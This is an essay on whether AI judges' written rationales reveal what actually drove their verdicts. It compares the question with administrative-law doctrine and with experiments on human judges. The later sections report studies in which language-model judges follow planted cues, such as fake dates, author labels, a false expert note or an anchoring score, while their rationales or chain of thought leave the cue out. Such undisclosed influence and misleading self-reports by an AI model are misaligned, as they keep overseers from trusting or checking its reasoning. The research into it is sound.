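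Christopher Wright, then the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, told the same panel that many supposed rationalizations are innocent, because companies often hire new lawyers for an appeal. Those lawyers make clearer arguments than the agency first heard, and the agency's reply is new only because it answers a new argument. Levin was willing to relax the rule a little and accept reasons the agency had properly considered internally, even if its heads never wrote them down. A trace could make that exception workable for an AI judge. If the argument about the old file appears in the reasoning text before the verdict, the judge did not invent it for the reviewer.

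Shapiro and Murphy go further, proposing that agencies be free to defend a rule with later justifications, provided that these rest on information the public had a chance to criticize while the agency was writing the rule. In *Chenery Unmasked*, Murphy argues that the Court erred by laying down a categorical rule when later reasons are sometimes sensible, and that courts have responded by evading it. He says that because judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient review, they can replace it with a more flexible one. These proposals answer the complaint about waste well but do less about Levin's worry, because an agency attached to its policy can also search old evidence for new arguments.

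A recent challenge to the Chenery rule concerns questions of law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes and held that each statute has a single best meaning, which courts must find for themselves. A court then seems to have little reason to care how the agency justified its reading. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a case about air pollution permits, the D.C. Circuit said there is "reason to think" that the Chenery rule no longer covers pure questions of statutory interpretation, but left the point open. The agency had also said at the time that its rule matched the best reading of the statute, and the judges thought it clear that it would have acted on that ground alone. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) cites another federal judge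 who concluded that the Chenery rule does not limit arguments about what a statute means.

An exception for questions of law would fit the original reasoning in *Chenery*, which protects choices that belong to the agency. It would also suit AI judges. If a person has to decide what "no data loss" covers, the AI judge's reasons for its own reading are at most a useful suggestion, and it doesn't matter when the AI judge produced them.

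### What caused a decision and what justifies it

Much of this dispute comes from confusing why someone made a decision with whether there is good reason for it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) separates the two using a distinction from philosophy. A motivating reason is the one that moves a person to act, while a normative reason counts in favor of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In the paper's example, John gives blood because it is an easy way to get tested for a disease he may have. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

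Babic and colleagues use the distinction to criticize a popular way of explaining AI decisions. Suppose a complex model refuses Steve a loan. Software such as LIME builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer for Steve, then reports which factors mattered in the simpler model, such as his income. It would build a different one for another applicant, because a simple model can match the complex one around a single case but not across all cases. They call the resulting explanation a rationalization because it is presented as a motivating reason but isn't one.

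They would rather ask for a justification, which people can work out after the decision because it makes no claim about what caused the decision. They compare this to an appeals court, which examines the quality of a trial judge's reasons but not the judge's motives, unless there was something like a bribe. Behavioral research, they add, suggests that a judge's opinion may not reveal the real causes of the ruling. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, much as they trust paracetamol without fully knowing how it works.

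The argument is convincing when the question is whether one decision should stand. If the bug fix protects users' data, the company should keep it, however the AI judge reached its verdict. But the comparison with appeals courts leaves out agencies, whose decisions courts can overturn under *Chenery* even when a good justification exists. The cause of a verdict also matters for the next case. Suppose the judge passed the fix because a comment in the code named a famous engineer as its author. Someone could still justify the verdict if the fix happened to be safe. The next fix with the same name on it might destroy files, and no one could predict that from the justification for the first. Babic and colleagues also require reliability, but a company has to establish that by testing many verdicts against known answers, not by justifying one of them.

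### Before the verdict, after it, or on request

Each piece of text a language model produces depends on what came before, so if an AI judge writes its rationale first, the rationale can influence the verdict. But the model may have favored one verdict from the start and written a rationale to support it, as Ross's policy director did. Making the judge record its evidence before the verdict would not remove that possibility.

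If the verdict comes first, the written rationale cannot have contributed to it, though it may still accurately describe what did. A court would probably not care about the order, as long as the judge issued both together. In *Anderson*, the trial judge announced the result before anyone had drafted the detailed findings. The order of verdict and rationale also matters less when a model reasons at length before its answer, because it may have settled on a verdict during that reasoning.

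The Chenery rule is aimed at rationales written only when a reviewer asks for them. By then, the company may have switched to a newer model, or it may show the model only part of the trace. In either case, the answer is an interpretation of someone else's decision, like Nielsen's memo, which set out her "understanding" of Duke's decision. Even the original model, given the whole trace, can construct a reason that played no part in the decision.

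How much should such an answer reassure a reviewer? Suppose that 5% of verdicts are wrong, and that the judge can give a persuasive defense of 98% of its correct verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a verdict is wrong, given a persuasive defense, is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.98} \approx 4.6\%$$

The defense has barely changed the chance that the verdict is wrong. If a test succeeds for 98% of correct verdicts but only 10% of wrong ones, a successful test lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The defense can still be useful if it shows the reviewer what to test. In the bug-fix case, the reviewer can easily check the code to see whether the old file stays in place until the new one is complete.

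A company could follow *Regents* quite closely by letting the AI judge clarify the reasons in its original rationale, but requiring a new verdict before accepting any new ones. The objection about waste is weak when a new verdict costs cents, although a verdict that has already shaped a model in training is harder to revisit. The company should record any later answer with its date and the question that prompted it, so that nobody mistakes the reviewer's suggestion for the judge's reason.

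### What a timestamp settles

Logging software can record when the model produced its rationale and its verdict. If the timestamps are accurate and nobody has altered the text, a reviewer knows that the model did not make up the rationale in response to a complaint. This is what the Chenery rule requires.

But a timestamp shows only when the reasoning was written, not whether it influenced the verdict. Ross gave his reason when he announced his decision, so his memo was on time. The internal papers exposed it because they showed what he had been doing months earlier. Times in a trace can also be evidence against a rationale. If the reasoning text declares the fix acceptable at 10:02 and the first test runs at 10:05, the tests probably did not produce the verdict, even if the rationale cites them. The reverse order proves much less, because a judge that ran every test before writing about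 the verdict might still have passed the fix if the tests had failed.

The D.C. Circuit had to infer what the environmental agency would have done on one ground alone, because nobody could rerun the decision without the other ground. But with an AI judge, a company can change one test result from a success to a failure, ask for the verdict several more times, and see whether the judge still passes the fix.

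## What written reasons reveal about human judges

To test whether a detail affects human judges' decisions, researchers give versions of a case that differ only in that detail to different groups of judges. They don't give both versions to the same judge, because the judge would remember the first. If the groups decide differently, the detail probably mattered, and the researchers can then check whether the judges' written reasons mention it.

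Experiments of this kind help to separate two questions that people often confuse: whether written reasons show why a judge decided a case, and whether having to write them improves the decision. The answers can differ, because a duty to explain might make judges more careful even if their explanations leave out what influenced the decision.

### One appeal, two defendants

In Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal modeled on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied armed group with ammunition, fuel and officers while knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The two sides disagreed only about whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed"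 at the crimes, and they agreed that the judges had to acquit him if it does.

The experimenters varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later joined a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A defendant's nationality and remorse have no bearing on whether he committed the crime. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal, one favoring the defense and the other the prosecution. A judge could find grounds for setting either decision aside.

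Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The votes, all listed in the study's *Online Appendix*, show that the defendant mattered more.

| Convictions upheld | Precedent favors defense | Precedent favors prosecution | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
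| Both defendants | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld 41% of the convictions when the defendant was Horvat and 87% when he was Vuković, a gap of about 45 percentage points. If the defendant had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred experiments. The precedent had no detectable effect, and judges upheld the conviction slightly more often when the precedent favored the defense.

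The size of the gap is uncertain. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those votes narrows the gap to about 40 points. With so few judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points.

A larger study points to the low end of that range or below it. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American group. They found a nine-point gap between the two defendants, and chance could produce one that size about 6% of the time. The judges also chose a prison sentence, after instructions that gave 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Judges who saw a higher number tended to set longer sentences, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Irrelevant details probably do influence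 judges, but 45 points is a poor estimate of the size of that influence.

Law students are also a poor guide to how judges decide. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools, and the students' decisions followed the precedent rather than their sympathies. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the precedent strongly affected its decisions as well. A model that follows precedent in one war crimes appeal may still respond to irrelevant details in other cases.

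### What the judges wrote

Nobody could have discovered the defendant's influence by reading the judges' reasons. Only one judge, who upheld the conviction, mentioned Horvat's remorse. That judge dismissed it, noting that Horvat had done nothing to restrain the killers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". The others wrote about the statute, the precedent, the general's knowledge of the crimes and the effects a ruling might have on future wars.

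Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent. Ten followed it, and ten explained why they did not have to. The usual way to avoid the precedent that favored the defense was to call its key sentence "dicta", a remark that the earlier court did not need to make to decide its case. Five of the six judges who discussed that precedent in Vuković's case set it aside. When the precedent went against Vuković, all five judges who discussed it followed it. One of them conceded that its key statement was dicta and proposed turning it into binding law. The groups are too small to show that sympathy determined which argument a judge chose, but judges could clearly have used the dicta argument to reach either result.

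Each of these arguments was defensible. Spamann and colleagues explain that the real tribunal had required specific direction in one decision and rejected the requirement in another. A reviewer who checked whether an opinion connected the facts to the conclusion, as *State Farm* requires, could have approved most of the opinions on both sides. Checking the quality of the reasons can expose a decision that nothing supports, but not bias in a choice between two decisions that a competent judge could defend.

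A few opinions did contain clues for a careful reader. Two judges who overturned Horvat's conviction wrote that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. His lawyers had not made this argument and had limited the appeal to the question of specific direction. No judge offered the same argument for Vuković. A reviewer with the briefs could notice that these two judges had gone beyond the dispute and ask why. Several judges complained that they had too little time, so haste was a possible cause, but the reviewer could not tell whether haste, sympathy or a misreading was responsible.

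The pattern appeared in the judges' votes but not in their written reasons. Someone who counted convictions by defendant would have seen it at once without reading any opinions, but would not have known which judges would have voted differently if they had received the other defendant. The same limit applies to reviewers of an AI judge. A reviewer who reads one trace may find nothing wrong with it, even when a count across many traces shows that fixes by a famous engineer pass more often than similar fixes by unknown ones.

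### When the rules discourage an honest explanation

Judges may also leave a proper influence out of their written reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, with a narrow exception for a small set of "guiding cases". In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) tested this in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* by giving 48 Chinese judges the same war crimes appeal with one of three precedents. Of the judges who received a precedent strongly favoring the defendant, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the two weaker precedents.

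Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, but a computer record of the documents on their screens showed that 68% opened it first. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute. The groups were small, and in the seven-country study even the strongest precedent lowered the share of convictions upheld by only about six points, so the size of the effect in China may be partly due to chance. But the judges' reading habits alone contradict the idea that they regard earlier cases as unimportant.

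The record of what a judge read can also overstate a document's influence, so the time a judge spends on a document is weak evidence that it mattered. American judges spent a larger share of their time on the precedent than judges in every other country but one, and most of them wrote about it, but it had no detectable effect on their votes.

The Chinese result implies that forbidding an AI judge to consider something makes its rationale less useful for checking whether it obeyed. If the instructions forbid considering who wrote the code, a judge that obeys will not mention the author in its rationale, but neither will one that considers the author and has merely learned what a rationale should look like. The instruction may still improve the verdicts.

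### Does writing reasons reduce bias?

Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning a conclusion that seemed sound in their heads looks unbalanced when they try to write it down. If this happens often, a duty to give reasons could improve decisions without making the reasons more candid.

The war crimes experiment cannot test this idea, because every judge in it had to give reasons and knew this from the start. The requirement did not remove the defendant's influence, but without a comparison group of judges who did not have to give reasons, we cannot tell whether it reduced that influence.

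Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested serving Chinese judges, some of whom read material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material affected judges significantly less when they had to write their reasons before deciding than when they went straight to the decision.

In a second study in the same article, Liu made judges wait and think before they decided, and the effect was similar to that of writing. The benefit may come from slowing down, with writing as one way to make people do so. If so, the written reasons are a by-product of slowing down, and we cannot measure a judge's care by how full or elegant they are.

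The third study found that leaving the writing to someone else, as many judges do with their law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. This result casts some doubt on the practice in *Anderson*, where the winning side's lawyer drafted the findings. The Supreme Court found that the conclusions in that case were the judge's own, but a judge who does not have to write may still reach worse conclusions.

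A Swedish experiment found much weaker evidence. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) sent a short scenario to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who sit beside the professionals but have no legal training. In the scenario, a witness in an assault trial turns out to have served a prison sentence for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to say how far this conviction counted against the witness's credibility. In half of the questionnaires, they first had to give reasons why it would matter and reasons why it would not.

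| Group | Instruction | Number | Conviction not relevant | Somewhat | Clearly or strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judges | None | 143 | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Professional judges | Give reasons for and against | 96 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Lay judges | None | 201 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Lay judges | Give reasons for and against | 171 | 61% | 30% | 8% |

The exercise seems to have removed the few extreme answers among the professionals. Seven of those answers came from judges who gave no reasons. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that the exercise lowered the weight professionals gave to the conviction, but only a 38% probability that it did so for lay judges. They called the main result inconclusive. Most respondents already gave the conviction little or no weight, so there was little bias to remove.

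The comparison may also be skewed because fewer professionals returned the questionnaire when it asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded those who returned it without giving any. The judges who remained may have been more conscientious than the rest, which would explain some of the small benefit. The scenario also has no agreed right answer. A conviction for arms trafficking might reasonably count a little against a witness, so giving it less weight is not always an improvement.

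That problem extends beyond the Swedish study. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that earlier research had asked whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it affects their willingness to depart from a formal rule when following it would be unfair. They designed and preregistered four experiments on such cases. People generally expect a duty to give reasons to make judges deliberate more and keep more closely to the law. Whether closer adherence is desirable depends on the law, or on the rubric. Suppose that a fix prevents all data loss but makes saving a thousandth of a second slower. It would fail a strict reading of requirement four in the bug-fix case. An AI judge that has to justify its verdict against the written criteria might reject such a fix more often, and its rationale would be hard to fault, but the company would lose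 a good fix.

### Officials who had to justify their contracts

Experiments with invented cases leave out what officials stand to gain or lose from real decisions. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) found a natural experiment in American government procurement, where a new law required reasons for some contracts but not others.

The contracts belonged to a program for small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people and groups. Before March 2011, officials could award these contracts without competition and without explaining why. From then on, they had to write a justification for any contract over $20 million that they awarded without competition, get another official to approve the justification, and publish it. Smaller contracts stayed exempt. The rules on when officials had to hold a competition did not change, so a change in their behavior would probably be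 due to the new requirement to justify awards.

Stiglitz compared large contracts with small ones, before and after the reform. Let $L$ be the share of large contracts that officials opened to competition, and $S$ the share of small ones. The estimated effect is

$$(L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the change among small contracts removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a general push for competition. The method assumes the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly did before 2011.

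Stiglitz's 2021 working paper covers about 2,000 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. Stiglitz estimates that the requirement raised the share of large contracts open to competition by 25 to 35 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. A separate comparison of contracts just above and just below $20 million gave a larger estimate, about 50 points. That figure is less reliable because, according to the published article, sophisticated organizations positioned their contracts around the threshold, so the contracts on either side were not really alike. The estimate of 25 to 35 points hardly changed when Stiglitz left out contracts within $1 million of the threshold.

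This is a large effect, but writing was only part of the requirement. An official also had to persuade a colleague and make the decision public. The study cannot separate the effects of these burdens, and it measured how often officials held competitions, not whether the government got better work or lower prices. The requirement also had drawbacks. Agencies awarded fewer large contracts, and firms owned by Native American tribes and Alaska Native corporations became less likely to win them, while firms near Washington, D.C., became more likely. The working paper suggests that firms near Washington may have had easier access to lawyers who knew how to prepare a justification.

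Officials could also avoid the requirement by holding a competition, so the contracts that account for the increase in competition have no written justification. Someone who studied only the published justifications would miss the main thing the rule achieved, and might conclude from these dull, formulaic documents that it had achieved nothing.

### Which effects could carry over to a model

The studies give fairly good evidence that judges' reasons can omit what influenced them, and AI judges' reasons can have similar omissions. The evidence that requiring written reasons improves decisions is mixed. The results were encouraging in China, there was almost no effect in Sweden, and a large change in American procurement may be largely due to approval and publicity. No study measured both what the reasons omitted and whether requiring them improved the same decisions. The two findings are compatible,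 though, because requiring reasons can discipline a decision-maker even when those reasons are a poor guide to what caused the decision.

Stiglitz's working paper describes three ways this discipline might work. Having to explain a decision may make people deliberate and consider interests other than their own. It also allows someone else to review the decision and impose a penalty, and it puts the decision-maker's reputation at stake.

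Deliberation is the most likely of these to carry over to a language model. A model gains nothing from waiting, but what it writes before a verdict can influence the verdict. An AI judge that must first list the evidence for and against a fix may detect that it has none about data loss. A company can use Liu's design to test whether this helps. It would add a cue, such as a famous author's name, to half of the cases, and have the judge decide some cases immediately and others only after writing reasons. If the name affects the verdicts less when the judge writes reasons first, the requirement is worth keeping, even if the reasons never mention the name.

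The effect of review on human officials carries over only in part to AI judges. An official who expects a hostile reader may drop a weak decision before anyone sees it. A company can tell an AI judge that an expert will check its work, but any change in the judge's behavior would come from patterns it learned in training, not from fear of the consequences. Developers could try to produce a similar effect by rewarding verdicts that survive an expert's check. They would have to reward correct verdicts rather than convincing rationales, or the model might learn only to justify its verdicts more persuasively.

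Concern for reputation is a human motive, and so is the wish to avoid effort, which probably explains some of the procurement result. An official may hold a competition to avoid preparing a justification and defending it to a colleague. A model can produce an explanation in seconds, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid decisions that need one.

The people who work with the model have reputations and limited time, so requiring them to give reasons could affect them much as it affects other officials. An arbitrator who receives a draft award from the American Arbitration Association's system has left the writing of reasons to the system. In Liu's experiment, leaving that task to someone else made bias worse. The parallel is imperfect, because the system also proposes the result. But the arbitrator could read the main evidence and write a provisional decision, with a few sentences of reasons,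 before opening the draft. This would take some of the time the system saves, and it would record what the arbitrator thought before seeing the system's answer.

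## Whether an AI judge's stated reasons match what moved its verdict

Spamann and Klöhn's test, which uses two versions of one case, is easier to run on an AI judge than on a human one. An AI judge normally has no memory of earlier cases, so it can decide both versions. Researchers change only one cue between the versions, then check whether the verdict differs and whether the rationale mentions the cue.

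### Measuring shifts and acknowledgments

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used this design to find out whether AI judges favor recent writing. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions with two answers each and asked it to pick the better answer. They also told it that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, although they had made up both dates. When the first answer carried the 2025 label, GPT-4o picked it in 72% of the pairs. When the labels changed places, it picked the first answer in 42%. The verdict shift rate is the difference:

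$$0.72 - 0.42 = 0.30$$

GPT-4o may also favor whichever answer comes first, but that habit would raise both figures, so the subtraction largely removes it.

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the cue. It was zero for GPT-4o, whose 200 rationales cited qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned a date.

The text of *The Silent Judge* defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the tables give the net difference, which can be smaller. If $a$ pairs flip toward the answer labeled 2025 and $b$ pairs flip toward the one labeled 1950, the number of flips is $a + b$ and the net difference is $a - b$. GPT-4o's figures are consistent with anywhere from 30 to 86 flips in 100 pairs. The true number is probably near 30, because a judge has little reason to favor an answer labeled 1950. But a net shift near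 zero could hide many flips that cancel out.

### Labels that judges follow without mentioning

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the source of a text, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each condition had 100 pairs. Half of the experiments used ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and half used LitBench, a set of short stories. These are the results for dates on the stories:

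| AI judge | Net shift toward the "2025" story (points) | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice followed the date in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but none of the 200 rationales mentioned the date, so someone who read them all would not have learned that it mattered.

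Judges mentioned labels more often on the factual explanations, but the labels still affected their verdicts. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales for these explanations, yet its verdicts shifted by 37 points. The two rates don't show whether Gemma mentioned the date in the same pairs where its verdict flipped. If it did, it was openly giving a bad reason, and a reviewer could have caught it.

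Sometimes the figures are enough to show that a judge's rationales left out what moved its verdicts. When labels described a story's author as educated or uneducated, Qwen3's verdicts shifted by 74 points, but only 26 of its 200 rationales (13%) mentioned education. Those 26 rationales can cover at most 26 pairs, so at least 48 pairs flipped with no mention of education in either rationale.

A mention does not prove influence either. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on the factual explanations, yet the net shift was only 3 points. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that a model may write about a cue that played no part in its answer. An acknowledgment rate therefore measures disclosure, which is only part of faithfulness. Gender labels had no consistent effect, and no judge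 mentioned them.

A judge might fairly consider some of these labels. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts might reasonably trust an expert. Choosing a story by its date is harder to defend, and on average the labels moved verdicts more on stories (23 points) than on explanations (18 points). Judges mentioned the labels in only 2% of their rationales for stories, compared with 10% for explanations.

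All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to name the winner before giving a reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short rationales that a model gives after deciding, but it provides little evidence about models that reason at length before deciding.

### Newer judges, with tools and reasoning

Reasoning seems to make AI judges somewhat less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that three reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were less susceptible to various biases than judges that did not reason. But a highly accurate judge was not necessarily robust, and the length and order of the answers still tended to sway the judges.

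The closest equivalent for 2026 judges is an experiment in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). Its four judges, which included Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could run code, query databases and open files. Their job was to decide whether an agent had completed a task, and automatic tests determined the correct verdict. Each judge decided every case three times without a cue and three times with a false note in its instructions. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict.

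The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it again confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to compare the runs with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then followed the note instead. A reviewer who compares the findings in such a trace with its verdict can see that they don't match. The two open-weight judges more often invented supporting evidence or stopped looking too soon, and those traces may appear consistent to a reader who doesn't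 check the evidence.

The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often in cases where they took more steps, so using tools more did not protect them from this error. However, hard cases may lead to both longer investigations and more reversals.

An expert's opinion is often useful, so ignoring it isn't the best policy. In cases where Sonnet 4.6's first verdict was wrong, the note pointed to the right one and corrected 30% of the verdicts. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%.

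A number can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In some runs they added a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier judge had given it a score below 4, which they had picked at random. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the models to disregard the note reduced the effect on the scoring task where the researchers tried them.

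When a judge has seen an earlier low score, its trace does not obviously show that score's influence on the verdict. The judge finds a few faults, which may be real, and marks the text down for them. The influence becomes clear only when someone removes the earlier score and asks the judge to evaluate the text again.

### Reasoning on the way to a verdict

Reasoning text, unlike an attached rationale, comes before the verdict and can shape it. The order seems to matter in training too. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict criminal sentences from explanations written by another model, which could see the correct outcome. The trained model predicted better and responded more consistently to changes in the facts when those explanations worked forward from the facts rather than backward from the outcome. Kumar (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that fixing the evidence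 before scoring made AI judges' verdicts less sensitive to labels.

Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict can still leave out what influenced that verdict. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that when something in the prompt biased a model toward an answer, its step-by-step reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found a similar result in models built to reason at length, which often followed hints that researchers had planted in the questions but rarely acknowledged them.

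More recent results are similar, at least for open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues planted hints toward wrong answers in hard science questions. When three small models chose the hinted answer, their reasoning omitted the hint in 39% to 48% of cases.

Where a cue appears also affects whether a model discloses it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue to the user's beliefs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. The researchers checked whether the answers followed those beliefs and whether the reasoning stated a decision to do so. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool, even when the wording was identical.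 They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's beliefs than when the cue made them explicit.

A tool-using judge encounters many cues in the same way these models did, though their tasks did not involve judging. In the bug-fix case, the judge would see a comment naming a famous engineer when it opened the file. If judges behave like these models, they would be less likely to mention that cue.

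Gema and colleagues also measured how much reading the reasoning helps. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to tell answers that followed a cue from answers that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it read both the reasoning and the answer. Without the reasoning, it scored at most 0.02 lower. When the cue had come through a tool, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

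Telling the company's judge to disclose everything might not make it disclose more. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in disclosure between cues in user messages and cues from tools for seven of the 15 models, and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less.

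### When the written steps are necessary

Many of these failures come from tasks that a model can do without writing anything down, and Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains the failures. If a model can reach its answer without written steps, its reasoning text may be post-hoc rationalization. If the task is too hard for that, the model needs the written steps, and someone who reads them can see much of what it is doing. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in the only two earlier experiments where the model clearly needed the written steps.

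This is a serious objection to generalizing from the cue experiments. A model can probably choose between two stories without writing out its steps, but it is less likely to be able to follow a half-saved file through several functions without doing so. Its written reasoning about requirement three may therefore be much more informative than a comment on a story's style.

Bürger and colleagues tested the argument on hard problems, including medical diagnosis. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. Then they removed or changed one fact about the patient and compared the results. Their measure also works for the bug fix. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs in which the judge passes the fix with the famous name in the code, and $p_0$ the share with the name removed. The share of passes that depended on the name is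 at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

provided that the name does not make the judge less likely to pass the fix on other grounds. If the judge passes the fix in 80% of runs with the name and 50% without it, then $R$ is 37.5%. The reasoning should mention the name in at least that share of the passes. If it does so in only 5%, it is leaving out an important influence most of the time.

In the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the stated reasoning. A patient's sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the answers were not necessarily biased, but the explanations were incomplete.

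The two sets of findings are compatible because a model may need written steps for one part of a problem and not for another. For example, it might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of need for the written text. At the lowest level, the model does not need the text at all. Above that, it needs the text to reach the answer, and at a higher level, to take the particular factor into account. They expect the text to become reliable when the model must spend several consecutive steps mainly on that factor.

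An AI judge needs many steps to work out whether an interruption destroys data, but a name can sway its verdict without any. Its reasoning text is therefore likely to be most informative about the technical substance of a verdict and least informative about simple biases. The evidence for the claim about biases is still limited, since the experiments used only four models from two open-weight families.

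*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to write reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behavior. Because training can change how informative this reasoning is, a company can't assume that a new version of its judge will write reasoning as informative as the last version's. The company may not be able to look this up, because according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

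### Explanations that help predict the next case

An explanation can be incomplete and still tell the reader something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, together with an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

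$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped the predictors. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that the models were reporting something about themselves, not just giving plausible reasons. The result was similar when the predictors read the reasoning text instead of the explanation.

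Most of the possible improvement was still missing, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation alone gave the reader no cause for suspicion.

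### True reasons that are not the whole reason

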